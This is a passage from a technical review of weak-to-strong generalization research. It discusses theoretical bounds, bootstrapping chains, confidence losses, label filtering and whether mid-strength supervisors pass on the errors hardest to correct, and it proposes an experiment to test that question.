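A limited number of labels can have a similar effect without any penalty. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's analysis, a student with fewer labels than features can't reproduce every detail of the supervisor's rule, and the missing details may contain more noise than signal. In some cases, the student improves in two separate ranges of label counts but not between them.

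EleutherAI's first student had probably already received most of these benefits. It learned from a trained model's labels, so many of the label errors were likely systematic, and the student had already had a chance to average out the others. EleutherAI also stopped training early and used a loss that mixed the student's own predictions into the weak labels. This would have left few errors that a second round could remove. EleutherAI did not test this explanation.

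Self-distillation can also help models that have not yet been finetuned for a task. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B on its own answers to multiple-choice questions, and its accuracy rose from 43.1% to 49.0%, close to the 49.6% it reached when trained on correct labels. Qwen3-0.6B improved from 52.6% to 59.2%. These models may have become better at the question format without learning new facts.

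Something similar may explain the results of *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026). Researchers at Apple sampled programs from Qwen3-30B-Instruct and finetuned it on them without checking whether they worked. Its score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. The sampling settings limited the range of programs the model could produce, so finetuning on them could have made it use its better approaches more consistently.

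The benefit is not guaranteed. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) found that training on unfiltered answers could make a model worse, and that stricter checks by the model itself could improve the data. It also warns that self-training can reinforce systematic mistakes, which a model is likely to miss when it checks its own work.

### What the bounds imply as disagreement shrinks

Yao and colleagues proved that a student's error can't be far from its supervisor's if the two models make similar predictions. Write D for their disagreement, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If error is measured the same way, then

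supervisor error − C√D ≤ student error ≤ supervisor error + C√D

where C is a positive constant. The lower bound limits how much the student can improve, and the upper bound limits how much worse it can get. Both approach the supervisor's error as D shrinks, but slowly, because D has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve the range. If D is 0.01, the student's error can still differ from the supervisor's by up to 0.1C.

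Training on weak labels minimizes the student's disagreement with its supervisor. The more closely the student fits those labels, the less room it has to do better or worse than the supervisor. In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia models, longer training brought the students' accuracy down towards their supervisors'.

The bounds are simpler for accuracy. If two models disagree on 2% of examples, their accuracies can't differ by more than 2 points.

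These bounds don't show whether the student will be better or worse than its supervisor. For that, Yao and colleagues extended Charikar and colleagues' guarantee to KL divergence:

student error ≤ supervisor error − D

This version measures the divergence in the opposite direction and again requires a convex set of possible students, one of which is exactly correct. Under these conditions, D can't exceed the supervisor's error, because error can't be negative. A student of an almost perfect supervisor must therefore almost agree with it.

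The guarantee is less useful when the ceiling is imperfect. As in the original guarantee, a ceiling error of ε loosens the bound by an amount proportional to √ε. Suppose the ceiling's error is 0.01 and the supervisor's is 0.02. Leaving constants aside, the extra term is 0.1, five times the supervisor's error, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student improves.

Disagreement also limits how much the student's calibration can differ from the supervisor's. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, on 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%. In the experiments, larger supervisors produced more accurate students, but the students' calibration error first fell and then rose as supervisor size increased. So the supervisor that produces the most accurate student may not produce the best-calibrated one.

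### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Bootstrapping trains a chain of progressively larger models, replacing one large gap between supervisor and student with several small ones. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models, so each chain had three rounds of training. On chess, bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the largest students. In preliminary experiments, it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

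Burns and colleagues attribute the difference to how PGR varied with the gap between supervisor and student. On chess, PGR was high for small gaps and low for large ones, so several small steps should work better than one large step. On the other two tasks, PGR was roughly constant or higher for large gaps, so there was less reason to split a large gap into smaller steps.

Suppose a supervisor scores 60% and three successively larger models have ceilings of 70%, 80% and 90%. The following PGRs are invented to resemble the three tasks:

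| Task | PGR in one large step | PGR in each small step | Student after direct training | Student after bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.05 | 0.4 | 61.5% | 78.2% |
| Language | 0.5 | 0.3 | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Reward modelling | 0.1 | 0.1 | 63.0% | 65.6% |

The last row suggests this explanation is incomplete. Even at a constant PGR of 0.1, bootstrapping should add 2.6 points, because the final student learns from a more accurate supervisor. A preliminary experiment could have missed an effect this small. Alternatively, labels from a bootstrapped model may be less useful than its accuracy suggests.

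Bao and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model under a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor. The model scored 53.0%, and its supervisor scored 39.8%. But when each of the two supervised a 3-billion-parameter student, the student of the more accurate 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 60.4%, and the student of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 61.4%.

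All five of their chains ended below direct training from the smallest supervisor, and longer chains did slightly worse than shorter ones. At 14 billion parameters, the full chain reached 76.8% and direct training reached 77.7%. The differences are small and come from single runs, but three more chains with a different training objective also ended lower. Direct training already worked well across large gaps in these experiments, so bootstrapping had less to fix than on Burns and colleagues' chess puzzles.

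### How errors accumulate along a chain

Each model in a chain can inherit errors from the one before it and add its own. Suppose a supervisor is 60% accurate, and the first student corrects 40% of its errors but gets wrong 3% of the questions it answered correctly. The student is then 74.2% accurate. The remaining errors are likely to be the hardest to correct. If the next student corrects only 5% of them and again gets wrong 3% of the questions the previous model answered correctly, accuracy falls to 73.3%.

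An intermediate model that lacks a feature for some part of the task can also lose information that the original supervisor's labels contained. In the projection account, where students have unlimited labels, a larger model that can represent everything the intermediate model can will reproduce its predictions exactly. The later steps then add nothing, so any benefit from them must come from limited data or incomplete training.

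*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) tested a chain in which a weak model supervised GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then supervised GPT-4o mini. The intermediate step somewhat reduced the final student's loss of accuracy, but the weak model's errors still did considerable damage.

Filtering the labels between steps can make bootstrapping more effective. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a chain of Qwen3 models on chess puzzles, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Without filtering, the final student scored 39.1%, compared with 38.1% after training directly on the smallest model's labels. When a separate network selected the labels most likely to be correct, the chain reached 48.2% and direct training reached 44.1%. The filtered chain also outperformed a student trained on filtered labels from a near-peer, Qwen3-8B, which scored 46.1%. But the researchers had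 trained the filtering networks on puzzles with known solutions, so this chain benefited from correct information that ordinary bootstrapping lacks.

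## Whether mid-strength supervisors produce the errors hardest to correct

Mid-strength supervisors could be worse teachers than weaker or stronger ones if their errors are regular enough for a student to learn and still common enough to do serious harm. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested this idea directly. The closest experiments mostly provide evidence against it, although few cover the whole range of supervisor strength.

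### The argument and a toy case

The argument has three premises:

- Stronger supervisors make fewer errors.
- A larger share of a stronger supervisor's errors follows patterns that the student can learn.
- Students copy the errors they can learn and average out the rest.

The amount of error that a student copies is the supervisor's error rate multiplied by the copied share, the fraction of those errors that the student repeats on new examples. If the error rate falls with strength while the copied share rises, their product can be small at both ends and large in the middle. Here is a hypothetical case in which the strong ceiling is 100% and the student makes no errors of its own:

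| Supervisor accuracy | Supervisor error (points) | Copied share | Copied error (points) | Student accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 95.5% | 0.9 |
| 75% | 25 | 0.6 | 15 | 85% | 0.4 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 95.5% | 0.1 |

The 75% supervisor's student scores more than ten points below the other two students. The supervisor that is barely better than guessing is as useful as the one that is almost perfect.

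The first premise is true by definition, since supervisor strength means accuracy. The second is doubtful, because studies of whether errors become more systematic have had mixed results and none measured copying. The third is roughly right when the student has a suitable number of labels.

Even if all three premises are true, the copied error need not peak in the middle. It grows only while the copied share rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls. Between 55% and 75% accuracy, the error rate falls from 45% to 25%, so the copied share has to grow by 80% to keep the copied error level; in the toy case it grows sixfold.

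Suppose that on a yes/no task, the share of the supervisor's errors that the student copies rises in a straight line as the supervisor's accuracy goes from chance to perfect. The copied error then peaks above chance accuracy only if that share more than doubles over the range. If the share rises only from 0.4 to 0.7, the copied error is 20 percentage points at chance, about 14 at 75% accuracy and about 3 at 95%, so the weakest supervisors do the most harm.

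### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Mid-strength supervisors produce the worst errors" could mean any of the following:

- Students copy the largest share of a mid-strength supervisor's errors, so each error is especially hard to correct.
- Students copy the largest total amount of error from a mid-strength supervisor, so it does the most damage.
- PGR is lowest under a mid-strength supervisor.

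Only the claim about total error is true in the toy case. The 95% supervisor has the highest copied share and the lowest PGR, so its errors are the hardest to correct. They add little to the total error because there are few of them.

PGR depends on the copied share, much as it does for squared error. With w and s for the accuracies of the supervisor and the student as before, write k for the copied share. If the ceiling is perfect and the student makes no other errors, its error rate is k(1 − w), so

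s = 1 − k(1 − w)

PGR = (s − w)/(1 − w) = 1 − k

Under these conditions, PGR dips in the middle only if the copied share peaks there, regardless of the total copied error. If the copied share rises with strength, as the mid-strength argument requires, PGR will fall steadily, without a dip.

A similar identity holds when the ceiling is imperfect, if the supervisor and the student both make all of the ceiling model's errors and the supervisor also makes others. PGR is then one minus the share of the supervisor's other errors that the student copies. A student of this kind could have avoided those other errors.

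Real students don't meet these conditions exactly. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, students repeated 28.1% of the supervisor errors that the ceiling model avoided. The identity would give a PGR of 0.72, but the average accuracies give 0.46. The students must therefore have lost accuracy elsewhere, mainly by missing some questions their supervisors had answered correctly. PGR is a rough guide to copying because a low value can also mean that the student introduced many errors of its own.

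### The prediction and the results

If PGR falls as the copied share rises, most results contradict the second premise. PGR rose with supervisor strength on Burns and colleagues' language and chess tasks and in Liu and Alahi's image-recognition experiment. Lang and colleagues tested the same two supervisors on two tasks besides SciQ. On CosmosQA, a test of commonsense reading comprehension, PGR was 0.21 under both. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, it rose from 0.04 under the weaker supervisor to 0.18 under the stronger.

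Student accuracy also shows no sign of the dip that the toy case predicts. Across the three tasks, Lang and colleagues' student scored 9 to 15 points higher under the stronger supervisor. In Liu and Alahi's experiment, student accuracy must also have risen with supervisor strength, because PGR rose steadily while the ceiling stayed fixed.

The exception is the AIME competition problems, where Uzunoğlu and colleagues found lower PGR under stronger supervisors, as the toy case predicts. But the students fell short of students trained on correct labels by nearly equal amounts, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 points from the weakest supervisor to the strongest, and the middle supervisor's student had the highest score of the three.

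A narrow dip is still possible, since tests with only two or three supervisors could easily miss it. Liu and Alahi's strongest supervisor was also probably still well below the ceiling. A dip of more than ten points across a wide range of accuracy, as in the toy case, would have been much harder to miss.

### Ways to rescue the argument

**Noise near chance.** The toy case assumes that a student can average out all the random errors of a 55% supervisor, which takes many labels. With fewer, the student might learn so little that it has to guess on many questions. Suppose it guesses on 60% of questions under the 55% supervisor, on 5% under the 75% supervisor and on none under the 95% supervisor, and otherwise behaves as before:

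| Supervisor accuracy | Student error from guessing (points) | Copied error (points) | Student accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 30 | 1.8 | 68.2% | 0.29 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 14.3 | 83.3% | 0.33 |
| 95% | 0 | 4.5 | 95.5% | 0.10 |

Student accuracy now rises steadily with supervisor strength, although the copied error still peaks at mid-strength. Mid-strength supervisors could therefore pass on the most error without a plot of student accuracy showing it. Wu and Sahai's theoretical analysis supports the assumption about guessing, because it finds that the student of a near-chance supervisor ends up close to guessing unless the student has enough labels.

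But noise can explain a low PGR only when the supervisor is weak. On chess, PGR was highest when the supervisor was only slightly smaller than the student, which is where it should be lowest if the argument is right.

A student needs examples of an error pattern to learn it, and stronger supervisors provide fewer. Suppose a supervisor labels 10,000 examples and its errors fall into ten equally common patterns. A supervisor with 75% accuracy gives the student 250 examples of each pattern, but one with 95% accuracy gives only 50. The student might learn the patterns in the first case and miss them in the second, even if both supervisors' errors are equally regular. The share of errors the student copies could then peak at mid-strength, and PGR would dip there.

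With unlimited data, this peak disappears, because a student that imitated every supervisor perfectly would copy all of their errors, and the weakest supervisor would pass on the most. A peak in the middle therefore depends on the student having enough labels to learn common errors but too few to learn rare ones. Zeinalpour and Najafi's results are a reason to take this dependence seriously, because the gain in their analysis appears only within a limited range of label counts. An experiment with one dataset size could find a peak that disappears at another.

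The simplest explanation for the results is that the second premise is wrong for most tasks, and the copied share doesn't rise with supervisor strength. Weak models' crude rules may be easier for a student to learn than stronger models' subtler mistakes. The copied share would then fall with strength, PGR would rise, and the total copied error would be highest for the weakest supervisors. Without the second premise, the argument that mid-strength supervisors produce the errors hardest to correct no longer holds.

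Theory can't determine which explanation is right. For students that reproduce the part of the labels that their features can represent, Li and Cai prove that a supervisor's average squared error only limits the student's error to a range. The range runs from the error the student would have after training on correct labels to that amount plus the supervisor's entire error, provided that the student's features allow both extremes. If the student's error would be 2 with correct labels and the supervisor's error is 5, the student's actual error could be anything from 2 to 7. A curve of student error against supervisor strength could therefore have almost any shape within these limits, and its actual shape depends on the errors that real supervisors make.

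### How often students repeat mistaken labels

The most direct evidence would be how often the same student repeats the errors of different supervisors. Burns and colleagues measured this on their language tasks, using only the test questions that the supervisor got wrong. They plotted the results for several supervisor sizes but discussed only the effect of student size, reporting that larger students repeated fewer errors.

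They summarize the plot by saying that agreement falls as the gap between student and supervisor grows. If that also holds when only the supervisor changes, a student repeats a larger share of a stronger supervisor's errors. This would support the second premise and suggest that the errors hardest to correct come from supervisors nearly as strong as the student, not from mid-strength ones.

It seems to contradict the rise in PGR on the same tasks, but both can happen at once. Suppose the ceiling is 90%, every supervisor makes all of the ceiling model's errors, and the student repeats those errors whatever its labels say:

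| Supervisor accuracy | Errors the ceiling model also makes (points) | Other errors (points) | Copied share of other errors | Repeated share of all errors | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 30 | 50% | 62.5% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 10 | 10 | 40% | 70% | 0.6 |

The student repeats a larger share of the stronger supervisor's errors overall, because more of them are on questions the student can't answer. But it copies a smaller share of the errors it could have avoided. The errors that come from the supervisor fall from 15 points to 4.

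Agreement on mistaken labels therefore overstates copying, especially for near-peer supervisors. It also overstates copying near chance, because a student that guesses on a yes/no question repeats half of its supervisor's errors by accident. Goel and colleagues remove much of the first problem by counting only questions that the ceiling model gets right. However, they averaged the result over all pairs, and their four supervisors all had between 1 and 3 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how copying changes with supervisor strength.

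### The confidence loss

Another way to find out which errors are hardest to correct is to try correcting them. Burns and colleagues' most successful method on language tasks was an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradict the weak labels:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student's probability, weak label) + α × CE(student's probability, student's own answer)

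CE is cross-entropy. The student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and α sets how much weight it gets. The formula is equivalent to ordinary training on a mixed label:

mixed label = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student currently answers "yes". With α = 0.5, the mixed label is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. The supervisor favoured "no", but the student trains on a label that favours "yes". When α is at least 0.5, the mixed label never favours the opposite of the student's current answer, however confident the supervisor is.

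The student needs to learn what the task is before it can rely on its own answers, so Burns and colleagues increased α, the weight on those answers, gradually from zero over the first fifth of training. They also set the cutoff between "yes" and "no" so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes", which relies on knowing that the two answers are equally common.

Intuitively, once a pretrained student has learned from the labels which task is meant, its disagreements with the supervisor are more likely to be corrections than mistakes. This would explain why median PGR jumped from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the largest student. Students also repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors, and in a few cases they agreed with the correct answers more often than with their supervisors.

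The benefit was much smaller for narrower gaps. The loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning with smaller students, and on some datasets it reduced accuracy when the supervisor and student were close in strength. Part of the difference may come from α, whose final value was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

EleutherAI found only weak evidence of a benefit. The loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI estimated that its supervisor and student fall in a part of Burns and colleagues' range where the loss had little effect, so the two results agree.

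Judged by this method, supervisors nearly as strong as the student make the errors that are hardest to correct, partly because of how the method works. If a student's own answers are 85% accurate, reinforcing them is likely to help when the supervisor is 60% accurate and to hurt when it is 90% accurate, whatever kinds of errors the supervisor makes.

Lang and colleagues' results show that the student's own accuracy matters too. The table also includes their own method, selective training, which the next part of this section explains:

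| Task | Supervisor | Supervisor accuracy | PGR, naive finetuning | PGR, confidence loss | PGR, selective training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.7% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.9% | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 78.9% | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.2% | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 79.1% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

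On BoolQ, the confidence loss hurt the student under the weaker supervisor, GPT-2, and helped it under the stronger one, Qwen-1.8B, the opposite of the pattern Burns and colleagues found. The loss reinforces the student's own answers. After naive finetuning, the student was only 65.9% accurate under GPT-2, compared with 80.9% under Qwen-1.8B, so the loss reinforced more errors under GPT-2. The loss seems to help only when the student is already clearly more accurate than its labels, which a wide gap between supervisor and student makes possible but doesn't guarantee.

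### Filtering and replacing weak labels

Researchers can also discard the labels most likely to be wrong. Burns and colleagues trained students on just the 5–20% of examples in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. On both language tasks and chess, this helped when the weak labels were only around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once they were 70–80% accurate.

A supervisor that has learned a misleading rule can be confidently wrong, in which case its confidence doesn't reveal its errors. This seems to support the argument that mid-strength supervisors produce the errors hardest to correct, but Burns and colleagues found that the weak labels were typically well calibrated, so more confident labels were more accurate.

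A more likely explanation is that filtering discards at least 80% of the examples, and the remaining ones tend to be easy. With a 60% accurate supervisor, the improvement in label accuracy can outweigh this loss. With a 75% accurate supervisor, there are fewer errors to remove, but the student loses just as many examples.

Other experiments by Burns and colleagues show that easy examples can be less useful for training even when every label is correct. On several language tasks, they trained models on equally large sets of correctly labelled examples, capping the difficulty at a different level in each set. Including harder examples generally raised accuracy. Models trained only on easy chess puzzles did well on average, but on hard puzzles they did no better than the same models without finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

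A better filter can correct many of a mid-strength supervisor's errors. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each of its answers was correct. They compared this with choosing the answers to which the supervisor gave the highest probability. Both supervisors in their multiple-choice experiments were well inside the range between chance, which is about 27%, and their students' ceilings:

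| Student | Supervisor | Unfiltered labels | Most confident labels | Labels chosen by the network | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | OLMo2-1B | 74.7% | 75.1% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-0.6B | 86.0% | 85.7% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

The supervisor's stated confidence was almost useless for choosing labels, but its activations contained enough information to bring both students close to the results of training on correct labels. How hard these errors were to correct therefore depended on the method. The network needed correct labels from a related dataset, which somebody supervising a model on a completely new task might not have.

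EleutherAI had less success using the student's activations to filter the weak labels. The team trained simple classifiers on these activations to predict the weak labels, then dropped the roughly 10% of examples on which the classifier and the supervisor disagreed most. Students trained on the remaining examples did worse than students trained on all of them. Because the classifiers had learned from the weak labels, they may have reproduced the supervisor's systematic errors and disagreed with correct labels on unusual examples.

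Lang and colleagues' selective training replaces some labels instead of discarding them. They use other datasets with known answers to train the student to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. If the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on a label that gives 90% weight to the original weak label and 10% to the average label for similar questions.

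Selective training had the highest PGR in all six comparisons in the table above, including the BoolQ case in which the confidence loss did harm. It increased student accuracy over naive finetuning by 2.8 to 5.4 points with GPT-2 as the supervisor and by about 2.5 points with Qwen-1.8B. The smaller gain with Qwen-1.8B is consistent with stronger supervisors leaving fewer errors to correct. However, two supervisors, both arguably mid-strength, are too few to show whether mid-strength supervisors produce the errors hardest to correct.

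Burns and colleagues also tried several ways to make imitation harder. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students worse at reproducing them, especially early in training, but did not improve their final accuracy. Stronger regularization didn't help much either. Reducing imitation is useful only if the student gives correct answers in place of the errors it would have copied.

### Tasks on which mid-sized models do worst

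On some tasks, mid-sized language models do worse than both smaller and larger ones. This pattern suggests how a mid-strength supervisor could come to make unusually systematic errors, though it doesn't test the argument about supervisors.

The evidence comes largely from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, which had 1 billion to 540 billion parameters. Accuracy kept falling with size on four tasks and improved steadily on one. On the other six, it fell and then rose, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling.

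Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain a "distractor", an easier task that resembles the real one but often has a different answer. Small models can't do either task, so they answer almost at random. Mid-sized models can do only the distractor task, so they give consistently wrong answers. Large models can do the real task. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

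*Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper on the contest's results, gives an example involving negated questions. Answering a question about what a beagle is *not* requires the information that a beagle is a dog. A small model can't handle the question format and answers at random. A larger one associates beagles with dogs but doesn't account for the negation, so it picks the wrong answer with more confidence.

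A supervisor with this problem could make all three mid-strength claims true. Suppose 10% of questions contain a negation, and the student has enough labels to learn, separately for ordinary and negated questions, whichever way of answering fits most of the labels:

| Supervisor | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Accuracy on negated questions | Overall accuracy | Student accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
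| Small | 55% | 55% | 55% | 100% | 1 |
| Mid-sized | 85% | 10% | 77.5% | 90% | 0.56 |
| Large | 95% | 90% | 94.5% | 100% | 1 |

The mid-sized supervisor's student learns to ignore negation, while the students of the other two supervisors average out all the errors. Unlike in the original toy case, the share of supervisor errors that the student copies is highest for the mid-sized supervisor, so PGR is lowest for that supervisor. The mid-sized supervisor is more accurate than the small one overall but much less accurate on questions with negation, and an average over the whole dataset would hide this.

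Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that the way performance changes with scale depends on question difficulty. They tested 56 language models on MMLU and other multiple-choice tasks and grouped the questions by difficulty. As scale increased, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, fell and rose again. For one hard question, about the direction in which heat doesn't flow, smaller models gave the correct option an average probability of 18%, compared with 29% for the option that would have been right without the "doesn't".

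Part of this pattern may come from how Wu and Lo measured difficulty. They classed a question as hard if models below a certain scale did badly on it. The smallest models spread their probability fairly evenly over the options on every question, so the questions with the worst average scores would mostly be those on which somewhat larger models were confidently wrong. Performance on the "hard" group would then fall at first as models got larger, even if the confident errors had no common cause.

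More recent studies suggest that larger models do worse on only a minority of questions:

- *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared pairs of vision-language models from the same family on many types of question. The larger model did clearly worse in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The rate varied from about 1% on ScienceQA to 14% on BLINK, a test of visual perception.
- *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 problems out of 1,485 on which models with up to 10 billion parameters outperformed models with at least 70 billion. The smaller models were ahead by an average of 28.4 percentage points, though this probably overstates the real difference, since the researchers selected these problems because the smaller models did better on them.

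Both studies compare smaller with larger models, so they show where scale hurts but not whether still larger models would recover.

Weak supervisors may be less prone to distractors than the models in these studies, because researchers finetune them on correct labels for the task. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell steadily with model size on four tasks, but the trend became U-shaped or flat when the prompt included one solved example. Finetuning on thousands of labelled examples should make the real task even clearer. But Burns and colleagues mention that larger models did worse on some of their datasets even after finetuning on correct labels.

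### An experiment that could settle the question

Burns and colleagues came close to testing this directly by comparing real weak labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. However, they designed their linear-classifier experiment so that the student could reproduce every supervisor, which meant it couldn't show whether real supervisors' errors become easier to learn as the supervisors improve. Their experiment with whole language models showed that the kind of error matters, but they didn't analyze how its effect changes with supervisor strength.

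A decisive experiment would make the same comparison with one student and many supervisors:

1. Train about ten supervisors with accuracies spread evenly between chance and the student's ceiling. Weaken some by using smaller models and others by cutting their training short, in case the method affects the result.
2. Have every supervisor give yes/no labels to the same examples. For each supervisor, make a control set by taking the correct labels and flipping as many at random as the supervisor got wrong, with the same number of flips in each class.
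3. Train copies of the student on each set for the same number of steps, with several random seeds, and record accuracy throughout training.
4. Take the test questions that the supervisor gets wrong and the ceiling model gets right. Measure how often the supervisor's student is wrong on them, and subtract how often the control student is wrong on the same questions.

The last step estimates the copied share using the control student, which never saw the supervisor's labels. Its errors on these questions show how often a student would fail with nothing to copy. Multiplying the copied share by the proportion of test questions that qualify gives the total copied error. The experiment would therefore test each mid-strength claim separately.

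Comparing the accuracies of the two students would be misleading, because the difference would probably be largest for mid-strength supervisors whether or not the argument is correct. Near the ceiling, both sets of labels contain few errors, and near chance, neither student can learn much from a limited number of labels. Repeating the experiment with ten times as many labels would help to separate these effects. If a lack of data causes the peak, it should move towards chance as the control students of weak supervisors improve. If weak supervisors' errors are harder to learn, the difference near chance should stay small.

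Detecting a modest dip would take a fairly large experiment. Suppose students are about 85% accurate and their accuracy varies by 0.9 points between training runs, as it did for one of Cui and colleagues' SciQ students. With five runs per supervisor and 5,000 test questions, a 2-point difference between two students would be slightly more than twice its standard error. Ten supervisors with five runs each would take 50 training runs, and the controls would bring the total to 100 for one task and one dataset size.
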